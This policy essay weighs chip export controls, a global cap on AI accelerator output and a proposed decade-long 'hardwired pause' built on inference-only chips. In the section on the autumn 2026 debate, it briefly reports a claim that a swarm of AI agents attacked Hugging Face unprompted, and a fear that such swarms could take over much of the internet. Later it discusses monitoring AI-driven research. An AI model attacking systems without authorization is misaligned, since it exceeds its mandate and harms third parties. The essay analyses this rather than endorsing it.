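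After Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign companies began to advertise satellites without American components. A former congressman who voted for that law warns in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the chip bills would repeat the mistake. The comparison is stronger for ordinary chipmaking tools, which have several suppliers, than for EUV machines, because nobody else makes a light source that ASML could buy in place of the American one.

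Losing Chinese sales would also hurt toolmakers less now than in a slump. ASML can't fill all its orders for 2027 and 2028, so other customers might buy some of the machines it could no longer sell to China. They wouldn't buy all of them, because Chinese fabs buy mainly DUV tools and the worst shortage is of EUV tools.

Chip output affects AI capability, and CNAS (2026) argued in May that AI chip production had become the tightest limit on the growth of AI computing power. But Chinese AI companies don't have to use chips made in China. Nvidia still shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, more than Huawei did, and Chinese developers also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department did not move to restrict these rentals until November.

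By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. If all of them had been H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed, they would have equalled Huawei's estimated output for the year. Sales of finished chips on that scale could quickly cancel out the effect of controls on chipmaking tools. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling H200s to China.

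OpenAI argues that an American lead in chips lets American developers develop the most advanced AI at a more responsible pace and gives governments more time to improve safety standards and coordinate with one another. Those benefits depend on companies and governments using the time that way. If American companies instead build more powerful systems as fast as they can, the controls preserve their lead without making anyone safer.

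The delay also carries risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Kasanmascheff cites, warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and magnets. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing has already called the proposed controls a threat to global supply chains.

Critics also say that controls push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without controls China would make 100 units of computing power in the first year and double its output every year. With controls it makes only 25 in the first year, but it invests so heavily in its own industry that output grows 2.5-fold a year. Its annual output would overtake the no-controls level in the eighth year, and its total stock would do so in the ninth. If output grew 2.2-fold a year instead, annual output would not overtake until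 the sixteenth year. Controls can therefore strengthen a rival in the long run and still be useful to someone who thinks the next five years matter most.

Export controls are least useful if they encourage China to build its own chip industry without limiting what it can build. Banning only finished chips comes close to this, because it gives Huawei a protected market and leaves it free to expand. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complains that the ban has given Huawei a market worth $50 billion. But the Chinese government also promotes Chinese chips and makes companies seek approval to import Nvidia's, so ending the American ban might not bring those customers back.

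Ben Thompson, who blames TSMC's caution for the chip shortage, thinks China should be able to depend on TSMC. China would then have a reason not to attack Taiwan, because an attack would cut off its own supply of advanced chips. Chinese designers would also send fewer orders to SMIC, leaving it with less money and experience to improve its chips. But TSMC could make far better accelerators for Huawei than SMIC can. While TSMC is short of wafers, supplying Chinese customers would also leave fewer for American ones.

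The foundry rule of January 2025 already allows some of the dependence that Thompson wants. TSMC can make advanced chips for Chinese companies if the chips have too few transistors to count as AI accelerators. For example, it makes a 3-nanometre phone processor with 19 billion transistors for Xiaomi. An attack on Taiwan would therefore still cut China off from some of its most advanced chips, though not the ones it uses to train AI.

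## Limiting the total number of AI chips made

Under a production cap, governments would limit the output of AI accelerators in every country, whereas the United States uses export controls to reduce output in only one. No government has tried a cap yet. Recent proposals to slow AI mostly limit how companies use chips rather than how many are made.

### A cap compared with other limits

| Policy | What governments limit | What companies may still do |
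|---|---|---|
| Production cap | New accelerators made each year, for any buyer | Use the chips they have for anything, including training |
| Training limit | The amount of arithmetic in one training run | Make more chips, and run finished models on them |
| Data-centre limit | The number or power of the chips at one site | Make more chips, and build smaller sites |
| Export ban | Sales to particular countries | Make and sell chips everywhere else |

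Governments could enforce a production cap without knowing what happens inside a data centre, but a cap wouldn't stop any particular use of the chips that companies already own. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If a developer gets half of that speed in practice, 100,000 H100s would take roughly two and a third days to perform 10²⁵ operations. A bill in Congress would count a model trained with that many operations as advanced, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 17 times the computing power of those 100,000 chips. Even if fabs never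 made another accelerator, the largest developers could train models above the bill's threshold many times a year.

A cap would instead limit how much computing power all developers and users have between them in later years.

### What to count and who gets the chips

If governments limit the number of chips, designers will make each chip more powerful. Under a cap of 10 million accelerators a year, the computing power that companies add annually would still triple in five years if the average chip became 25% more powerful each year.

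Counting computing power avoids this problem, but officials then have to define it. Scher and colleagues use a measure called total processing performance:

2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × number of bits in each input

An H100 does 494.5 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that did twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers would get the same score, so a designer couldn't lower the score by switching to shorter numbers.

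Designers could still improve what the formula leaves out, such as memory and the links between chips. If these kept improving at the rate Epoch AI found over the past year, agents could do about 77% more work after a year, even if total arithmetic capacity stayed the same. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by limiting the total memory, as well as the speed, of unmonitored groups of chips. A production cap could also limit both.

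In *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, Burns (2024) suggests limiting the computing power of each chip, mainly to save energy and open the market to new companies. He doesn't say what the limit should be or how to enforce it. Unless the number of chips were also limited, buyers could order more of the weaker ones.

Governments also have to decide which stage of production to cap. A limit on finished accelerators could take effect within about a year, whereas a limit on new fabs would take at least three years. A limit on growth would be gentler. If growth were capped at 30% a year, for example, annual output could still almost quadruple in five years. Governments could also cap HBM, but other designers might then follow Huawei and make accelerators without it.

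A cap also makes chips more expensive, and the way governments hand out permits determines who gets the extra money. In a hypothetical example, chipmakers sell 100 units a year at a price of 100, and each unit costs 50 to make, so their total profit is 5,000. Governments then cap output at 60 units, and the price rises to 150. The chipmakers now make a profit of 100 on each unit, which raises their total profit to 6,000.

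If governments give out free permits in proportion to past output, chipmakers keep that gain and have a reason to support the cap. If governments auction the permits, chipmakers would bid up to 100 for each, and most of the 6,000 would go to the public. Either way, chipmakers have more reason to cheat, because a unit made in secret now earns them 100 instead of 50.

A limit on the number of chips also requires a way to decide which buyers get them. If the chips go to the highest bidders, the richest AI developers will get most of them. Officials could reserve some for universities, hospitals or new companies, but they would then be deciding who may develop AI.

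### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work, could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it, possibly for decades. Their draft is among the strictest proposals for slowing AI, yet its main method is a limit on training:

- The agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The limit is 10²³ for further training of models that already exist.
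- American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

The last rule supports the others by making a secret training run on a permitted group of chips impractically slow. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

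The only measure for new production in the draft's overview of chip controls is tracking, to prevent anyone from smuggling chips out of the monitored system. The overview sets no limit on how many chips fabs may make. Coalition members would also restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which governments would dismantle the existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country that later broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips still in place, it could start a forbidden training run quickly, leaving others little time to respond. The researchers chose the milder version to preserve the safe use of existing AI, and they admit they may not have found the best balance.

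A production cap would fall between the two versions. It would leave existing models running and reduce the number of chips that a rule-breaking country could seize in later years, but it wouldn't lengthen the time that country needs to start. Governments would also have to remove chips to do that. Such reductions have precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to each give up more than four thousand warheads. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties to support a training limit below what developers already do.

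### The argument for a cap

The case for a production cap has five premises:

1. AI progress depends on computing power.
2. New chips will supply most of that computing power.
3. Few companies can make the chips.
4. Governments can make those companies obey a limit.
5. Slower progress is worth the cost.

Critics of the first premise point out that developers also keep getting more out of the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁴ about two years later.

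If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, developers' effective computing power grows 7.5-fold a year, or 2.9 doublings. If the stock stopped growing, effective computing power would still grow threefold, or 1.6 doublings. Even this extreme limit would remove slightly less than half of the doublings, and an ordinary production cap would remove fewer at first because fabs would still be adding chips.

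The threefold figure is an average, and progress has been uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought a 7.2-fold reduction. The estimate may also be too low for 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

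But better algorithms also depend on chips. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and AI systems that do research run on accelerators. The more research AI does, the more a shortage of accelerators would slow the search for better algorithms. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. A cap would probably slow AI by more than the simple calculation suggests, but it couldn't stop it. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, rather than relying on scarce chips to slow it. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

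**Delay and the companies that already own chips.** The second premise is strong while output grows quickly. By the earlier estimates, chips made in 2026 account for about 33 million of the world's 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year.

If governments froze output at that level from the start of 2027, the world would have about as much computing power at the end of 2028 as it would otherwise have had in late 2027, a delay of just over a year. By the end of 2031 the delay would be about three and a half years, provided that output would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold every year. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. A cap on output could delay the growth of computing power by that long, though better algorithms would offset some of the delay.

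Under the freeze, companies that already have chips would keep them, and newcomers would struggle to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic may have 11 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2026. To match that, a newcomer would have to buy a third of a year's world output under the freeze, compared with 5% of 2028 output without it.

A cap could therefore give the present leaders lasting power over AI. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their own plan by arguing that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument supports limiting training better than it supports limiting production, because a training limit also applies to the leaders, while a production cap preserves their lead and makes it more valuable. Governments could reserve part of each year's output for newcomers, but this would help only slowly.

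The third premise holds for now because TSMC and ASML dominate their markets, but a cap would give countries outside the agreement a strong reason to build up their own chipmakers.

If China stayed outside the agreement and its output grew 2.5-fold a year from about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it would reach 23 million in 2029 and 59 million in 2030, overtaking the countries that had frozen theirs at 33 million. China's shortage of HBM makes such growth unlikely, but that shortage depends partly on export controls. If the controls held, the United States and its allies could perhaps keep a cap without China for several years, but they would give up much of their lead in the meantime.

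Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause in AI development. Under a production cap, catching up could take more or less time than that, depending on how well existing American chips kept their owners ahead. MIRI's solution is to make China a founding member with a veto. Taiwan would be harder to include, because China doesn't recognise it as a state and most countries have no formal relations with it. The researchers point out that Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for TSMC's fabs.

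Even governments that joined would be tempted to cheat or leave. A cap on accelerators alone would let TSMC keep its lines busy with phone and PC chips. A government could order TSMC to switch those lines to accelerators within months if enough memory and packaging were available. A cap on all advanced wafers would leave fewer lines to switch but would need much wider agreement because it would hurt many more industries.

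A limit on all advanced wafers would make phones, PCs and cars more expensive. A limit on accelerators alone would probably make them cheaper, because AI would use less of the wafer and memory supply that these products need. It would instead hurt people who use accelerators, including scientists and companies that run existing AI models.

Those losses are the weakest point of the fifth premise. Someone who wants to stop dangerous new models has no particular reason to make old ones more expensive to run, but a cap does both. If inspectors can see what chips are doing, governments can limit dangerous training and leave other uses alone. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how inspectors could work beside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. If this worked, a production cap would add little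 except that inspectors would have fewer chips to watch. A cap is more attractive if governments can count chips as they leave the fab but can't agree to inspect their use this closely.

### If companies agree on a limit themselves

TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers might fear AI enough to agree on a limit without waiting for governments, but American competition law would be a serious obstacle. Courts normally treat an agreement among competitors to restrict output like price fixing, because both raise prices, and don't let the companies defend the limit as reasonable.

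Chipmakers who agreed to limit production probably could not defend themselves against an antitrust case by citing safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law assumes that competition benefits the public and leaves exceptions to Congress. Chipmakers would be making much the same argument if they claimed that the world was safer with fewer chips.

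The courts would also have good reason to be suspicious. In the earlier example, a cap of 60 units raised the chipmakers' profit from 5,000 to 6,000. A cartel that cared only about money could choose the same cap and cite the same safety reasons. Memory makers with a record of price fixing would find it especially hard to convince anyone that their intentions were good.

Each company can still legally decide on its own to make fewer chips. TSMC is so dominant that it could slow the supply of accelerators for several years without any agreement. But its customers would have strong reasons to help Intel and Samsung expand, its shareholders would object, and governments that want more fabs would pressure it. Other chipmakers could legally follow TSMC's example if each made its own decision, as the memory makers say they did. However, they could not discuss how far to cut or promise to cut only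 if the others did, and a reliable safety agreement would require both.

AI developers face a similar problem. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits to the rate of AI progress, but he says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. An agreement on how to test models is easier to defend than one on how fast to improve them, because it still lets companies compete to offer better products.

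In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for slowing it down. Amodei may be sincere, but a company in the lead loses less than its rivals if everyone slows down. Likewise, the largest chip buyers would lose less than their rivals under a production cap they had helped to write.

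Congress could solve the legal problem by setting the limit itself or by passing an exemption for agreements that a public agency supervises. The companies would then be obeying a law, and the agency could refuse a limit that seemed designed to raise profits. Chipmakers would need similar protection in other countries where they sell, because competition authorities there could bring their own cases.

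### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay made slowing AI a mainstream political question in the United States. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI was playing a growing role in building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

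Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would limit chip production. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He stressed that he did not want to halt training or technical progress.

Neither the United States nor China welcomed the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China, while President Xi used a summit in New Delhi to promote a Chinese-led network for open-source AI (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Amodei conceded that the two countries might not be able to agree on a limit that each could verify. Within days, Trump was calling the campaign a conspiracy that helped China, and Chinese state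 media were calling it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option. On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

The next day, Sanders and Casar announced a much stricter plan than Amodei's. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had enough staff and had issued safety rules. During the pause, companies could not train or modify models above the 10²⁵ threshold, or release any not already released, according to The Standard. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could also face a "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' summary,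 *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The summary contains no limit on chip production. It mentions chips only indirectly, by calling for international agreements and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence in other countries. If the bill became law, fabs could keep expanding throughout the pause, and developers would have far more computing power when it ended. The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

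Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists its five principles for legislation:

- Companies must assess the risks before they start to train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it.
- A public agency, or testers it approves, must test and audit models and be able to block dangerous ones.
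- Companies must admit independent evaluators.
- Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The more capable a model is, the stricter the safety standards it must meet, and the authorities may stop training or release if it falls short.

These principles would slow AI by regulating models, and none of them concerns the number of chips made. Anthropic also acted on its own by postponing the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest and beginning to test a 14-day version of the waiting period.

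Critics doubted that waiting periods would slow AI enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called them "too fast" and said that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argued that regulators don't know how to tell in advance which models will be dangerous, so approving them one by one would do little except give companies a stamp of approval. Their argument gives some support to a production cap, which doesn't require judging particular models, but it supports a ban on large training runs equally well.

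In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asks him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. A production cap raises the same question. If China joined the cap and kept to it, Amodei's first objection would largely disappear, but the other two would remain.

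The only limits on chipmaking that Amodei supports are the MATCH Act's curbs on Chinese fabs, which serve his aim of keeping democratic countries ahead while they slow down. A cap on all countries' output would work against that aim, because the United States and its allies make most of the accelerators and would give up the most.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some of their leaders have joined calls for a law on AI, though the White House may resist it (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman who helped introduce the Sanders–Casar bill in the House, wants a pause to top the party's agenda from the first day. For that pause to limit the number of chips made, Congress would have to add a production cap to the bill and persuade Taiwan and South Korea to apply it to fabs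 on their territory.

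## Making chips that can run AI models but not train them

A production cap would leave fewer chips for people who only want to use existing models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper with a proposal meant to avoid this. For about ten years, fabs would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of little use for training new ones.

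The researchers call this a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. They also summarised it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in a Mint commentary, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

### Training and inference as computations

A language model consists mostly of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs, x, by a large table of numbers called weights, W:

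y = Wx

Inference means running a finished model without changing its weights. The chip works through the model's layers to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then starts again for the next.

Training begins with the same forward pass through the layers. The chip then compares the model's prediction with the correct text and works backwards from the last layer to the first. If δ stands for how strongly the error depends on each of a layer's outputs, this backward pass calculates two things:

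- Wᵀδ, how strongly the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the chip needs for the layer before
- δxᵀ, how strongly the error depends on each weight, known as the gradient

Finally, the chip adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The backward pass takes two multiplications for each one in the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass alone.

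Training also needs more memory. A common method stores 16 bytes for each weight: the weight itself at two levels of precision, its gradient, and two running averages of past gradients. Inference needs two bytes or fewer. A model with 8 billion weights therefore takes up 128 gigabytes during training but at most 16 during inference, not counting the intermediate results that both have to store.

Training needs the more precise copy of each weight because the updates are tiny. In a 16-bit format popular for AI, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. A 32-bit copy can accumulate many such small changes.

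Chips that train a model together also have to exchange results constantly. *Libtt* (2026) describes a training run on four chips designed by Tenstorrent. Each chip stores a quarter of the weights, gradients and running averages. It collects a layer's weights from the others before using them, and afterwards receives its share of the summed gradients. In a frontier training run, tens of thousands of GPUs have to exchange results this way before any can begin the next step, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Inference needs fast links only among the chips that hold one copy of a model, because copies that serve different users don't need to exchange anything.

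### How the hardwired pause would work

The plan has these main parts:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, on condition that each can verify the other's compliance. Other countries join if possible.
2. Fabs stop making training-capable chips, such as the Nvidia GPUs in the largest data centres, and begin to make inference-only chips.
3. Governments register the vast majority of existing chips and check that nobody is training new frontier models on them. Once there are enough inference-only chips, owners phase out the old ones.
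4. Inference-only chips may be built to run only approved models that have met safety standards.
5. Some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research.
6. The pause lasts about a decade, or longer if training doesn't become efficient too quickly.

Governments would enforce the change by controlling sales of training-capable chips, lithography machines and refined rare earths. Fithian accepts that either superpower might be able to build its own complete supply chain, but thinks doing so in secret would be very hard.

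The plan allows an inference-only chip to be capable of training, as long as it is so inefficient that even a large number of them would be of no practical use for it. If a chip were 100 times worse at training than a GPU, 10 million of them could still replace the 100,000 or more GPUs that Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. As fabs made more inference-only chips, regulators would have to require them to be even less efficient at training.

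### What a chip can leave out

Holliday says that inference-only chips would restrict the operations needed for training. This is difficult because the backward pass, like inference, consists of matrix multiplications. If programmers can make a chip multiply any two matrices, they can make it calculate gradients.

Leaving the necessary software off the chip wouldn't be enough either. *Libtt* took a training program written for Google's TPUs and, with a new layer of software in between, ran it on Tenstorrent's chips without changing the program's source code.

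Limiting a chip to low-precision arithmetic is also a weak barrier to training, because the chip can do the large multiplications while an ordinary processor keeps a precise copy of the weights. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a similar split on phones, whose neural processing units (NPUs) are mainly for inference. The phone's CPU stores the numbers that change during training and sends work to the NPU. The models have at most 4 billion weights, and the system trains only small additions to them. Still, the method shows that a chip can be used for training without handling every part of it.

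Slow links between racks would do more to hinder large training runs. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each rack of chips has to send out 2 terabytes of gradients after every step. At 1 gigabyte a second, that takes 33 minutes, so communication alone would take more than six years over a run of 100,000 steps. Developers could reduce this to about 23 days by training each rack separately for 100 steps before combining the results, though the model might learn less well. Limiting link speed slows training but doesn't prevent it, and it makes inference harder for models too large for one rack.

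The most secure option is to make the weights permanent. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday give the example of a chip with an approved model's architecture and weights built into its circuits. Such a chip can't store a different set of weights, and if its circuits can only calculate Wx, it can't perform the Wᵀδ step of the backward pass.

The Toronto startup Taalas already makes a chip that can run an AI model but not train one. The chip, called HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, while drawing about 200 watts. Nobody had published an independent test of these figures.

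Most inference-focused chips are much more flexible. Cerebras, for example, makes a wafer-sized chip that can both run and train models. It has 44 gigabytes of very fast memory. OpenAI uses the chip to serve a coding model at over 1,000 tokens a second and has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems through 2028, according to AI Central's *Cerebras*. *Exstill* (2026) proposes an intermediate design that fixes the model's architecture in the chip but loads its weights from memory.

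| Chip | Fixed in the silicon | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, a GPU sold for inference in China | No particular model | Can train, but more slowly than Nvidia's best GPUs |
| Cerebras wafer-scale chip | No particular model | Can train |
| Exstill | Architecture | Can test new weights for the same architecture |
| Taalas HC1 | Architecture and weights | Can test small additions to one model |

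Companies are investing heavily in inference hardware. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) describes Groq's absorption into Nvidia and a $1 billion funding round for the chip designer SambaNova. But these companies want faster and cheaper inference, and most of their customers have no reason to pay for a chip that cannot train. Of the four chips in the table, only the HC1 comes close to what the plan requires.

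### Cases that blur the distinction

Inference-only chips could do much of the arithmetic in reinforcement learning, a method developers use to improve models at tasks such as programming. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Suppose generating a token takes one unit of arithmetic and training on it takes three. If the model makes ten attempts of equal length and the developer trains it on one of them, inference accounts for ten of every 13 units, or more than three-quarters. The developer could do that share on inference-only chips and keep a small number of GPUs for the rest.

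Removing the backward pass therefore isn't enough to prevent reinforcement learning. The weights change after every update, so the inference chips have to load each new version before the next round of attempts. A chip with permanent weights can't do this, and a chip that accepts only approved models would reject the new version. This makes restricting chips to approved models essential. Even then, developers could use attempts by an approved model as training data for a different one, if they had enough GPUs to train it.

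Developers often fine-tune a finished model using a method called LoRA, which adds a small correction to the model's weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has almost 17 million weights. A typical correction is the product of two narrow tables that together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

The HC1 has rewritable memory for such corrections, which can change how the model behaves even though its weights are permanent. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* describes a model built into silicon as impossible to fix or fine-tune without a new chip, but this is true only of the permanent weights. Regulators would have to decide whether approving a model also approves any correction a user might add. If it does, users might undo some of the model's safety training. Otherwise, the chip must also check the corrections, and companies lose much of their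 freedom to adapt a model to their own work.

A chip that can only run inference can still be used to train a model without a backward pass. The developer changes the weights at random, runs the model before and after, and keeps the changes that reduce the error. This is very inefficient for large models, because a gradient shows how to adjust every weight at once, while a random change tests only one direction among billions. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random change captures on average one part in 8 billion of the gradient's squared length. If fine-tuning trains only a small correction to the weights, made up of 10 million numbers, that share is 800 times larger. The method therefore threatens limits on fine-tuning more than it threatens a ban on training frontier models from scratch.

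A model can also achieve more, without any change to its weights, by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, 100 attempts give it a 99% chance of success. A hardwired pause would let fabs keep making chips for this purpose, and the new chips might be much cheaper to run.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, criticises AI laws for assuming that companies make AI more capable mainly by training larger models, when companies were already turning to having models reason more during use. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* makes a similar criticism of American export controls. The hardwired pause has the same weakness, because chips that can't train models could still run existing ones for longer on each task. Some tasks would stay out of reach however long a model worked on them, but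 nobody knows in advance which ones.

Holliday responds to the fear of self-improving AI by arguing that inference-only chips prevent training "whether it's a human doing it or the previous model doing it". This is convincing for the training step, but existing models could still search for better algorithms, write the code for a later training run or improve the software that lets them act as agents. They would be less productive without GPUs to test their ideas, though small experiments don't need many.

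Other researchers therefore think a pause may require limits on inference too. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on inference among the powers that governments may need, partly to prevent uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses using automated classifiers to look for forbidden research in users' prompts and models' answers. Because inference takes relatively few chips, the classifiers would have to cover virtually all relevant clusters to give high confidence that no forbidden research was happening. They would also subject ordinary users to surveillance, which the hardwired pause alone would avoid.

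### Can the pause last ten years?

Fithian thinks cheating would be hard because of its scale. He estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train. Going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to the commentary in Mint. The chips' owners also leave records whenever they buy expensive equipment or claim tax deductions for it.

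Even if each of Astra's chips were worth five H100s, 100,000 of them would make up only about 1% of the estimated world stock at the end of 2026. A register that missed 1% of chips could therefore leave out enough for another Astra, though an evader would still have to bring them together and power them.

The tools for checking registered chips are also unfinished. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an Alignment Forum post, says its author knew of no prototype good enough to ensure that verifying inference would slow training substantially. Fithian agrees that the tools need more time.

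Better algorithms would make cheating easier each year, because training the same model would take fewer chips. The table shows how many of the same chips would be enough to train Astra in later years, assuming that it takes 100,000 chips about five months in 2026.

| Annual gain in training efficiency | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 69,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
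| 1.5 times | 44,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 3 times, the recent estimate | 11,000 | 410 | 2 |

The last figure isn't realistic, because progress would probably slow if researchers couldn't test their ideas in large training runs, and the gains from some methods may not carry over to small runs. Even so, a ten-year pause is plausible only if progress becomes much slower than it has been. *Is a pause enforceable* raises the possibility that every such policy eventually breaks down, once training runs become too small to detect. The scientific preserves could make that happen sooner if they published better training methods.

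But an evader that trained another Astra would only match existing models. To get well ahead of them, it would need more chips than the table shows.

Eichengreen and his co-authors use game theory to answer the fear of cheating. Countries that expect to deal with each other for years may keep an agreement because cheating for a small gain now could lose them the agreement's later benefits. But a fixed end date weakens this incentive. Suppose a ten-year pause is worth 10 a year to a country, and breaking the agreement brings a single gain of 40 but ends the pause. At the start, the country would give up 100 by cheating. With three years left, it would give up only 30, so it would gain more by cheating than by keeping the agreement. Its rival can foresee this and may decide to break the agreement first. An open-ended pause with regular reviews would have no known last year.

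Replacing the old chips with inference-only ones could make a sudden return to training less profitable. This is the main advantage of the hardwired pause over a simple order to use all chips for inference, which is the first option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Such an order could take effect much sooner because it wouldn't require new hardware. The AI Futures Project sees the order as a stopgap until governments have put in place measures that allow training to resume.

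Some supporters of a slowdown think a stopgap would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years, which is more time than the American lead over China allows without an international agreement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, but the ten-year plan assumes that China takes part.

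The fabs would still make it possible to break out of the pause, because they would keep expanding to make inference-only chips, and many of the same production lines could make GPUs again. Even if buyers' spending only stayed at its 2026 level, the earlier estimates suggest that fabs would make about 95 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At that rate, they could replace the entire late-2026 stock in about seven months, plus the months needed to process and package the first wafers. The pause would be more durable if memory makers had meanwhile stopped making HBM, because restarting that production would take longer.

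### Who would bear the cost

The hardwired pause would spare users much of the harm of a production cap, because they could keep using existing models and would probably pay less for them. They would, however, lose the benefits of better models. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Joel Brookhart, a SemiAnalysis analyst, expected no "material slowdown" in AI companies' growth from a pause in developing new models. He was discussing a pause that let companies keep their GPUs and buy more, so his forecast doesn't cover the cost of replacing those GPUs.

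A long pause would make chips with permanent weights much more attractive. Suppose such a chip and a GPU cost the same and both last five years, but the special chip does 1,000 units of work a year and the GPU does 200. The GPU can switch models, so it does 1,000 units over its lifetime. The special chip does 5,000 if its model stays in use for all five years, but only 500 if a better model replaces it after six months. With these invented numbers, the special chip is the better purchase whenever its model stays in use for more than a year.

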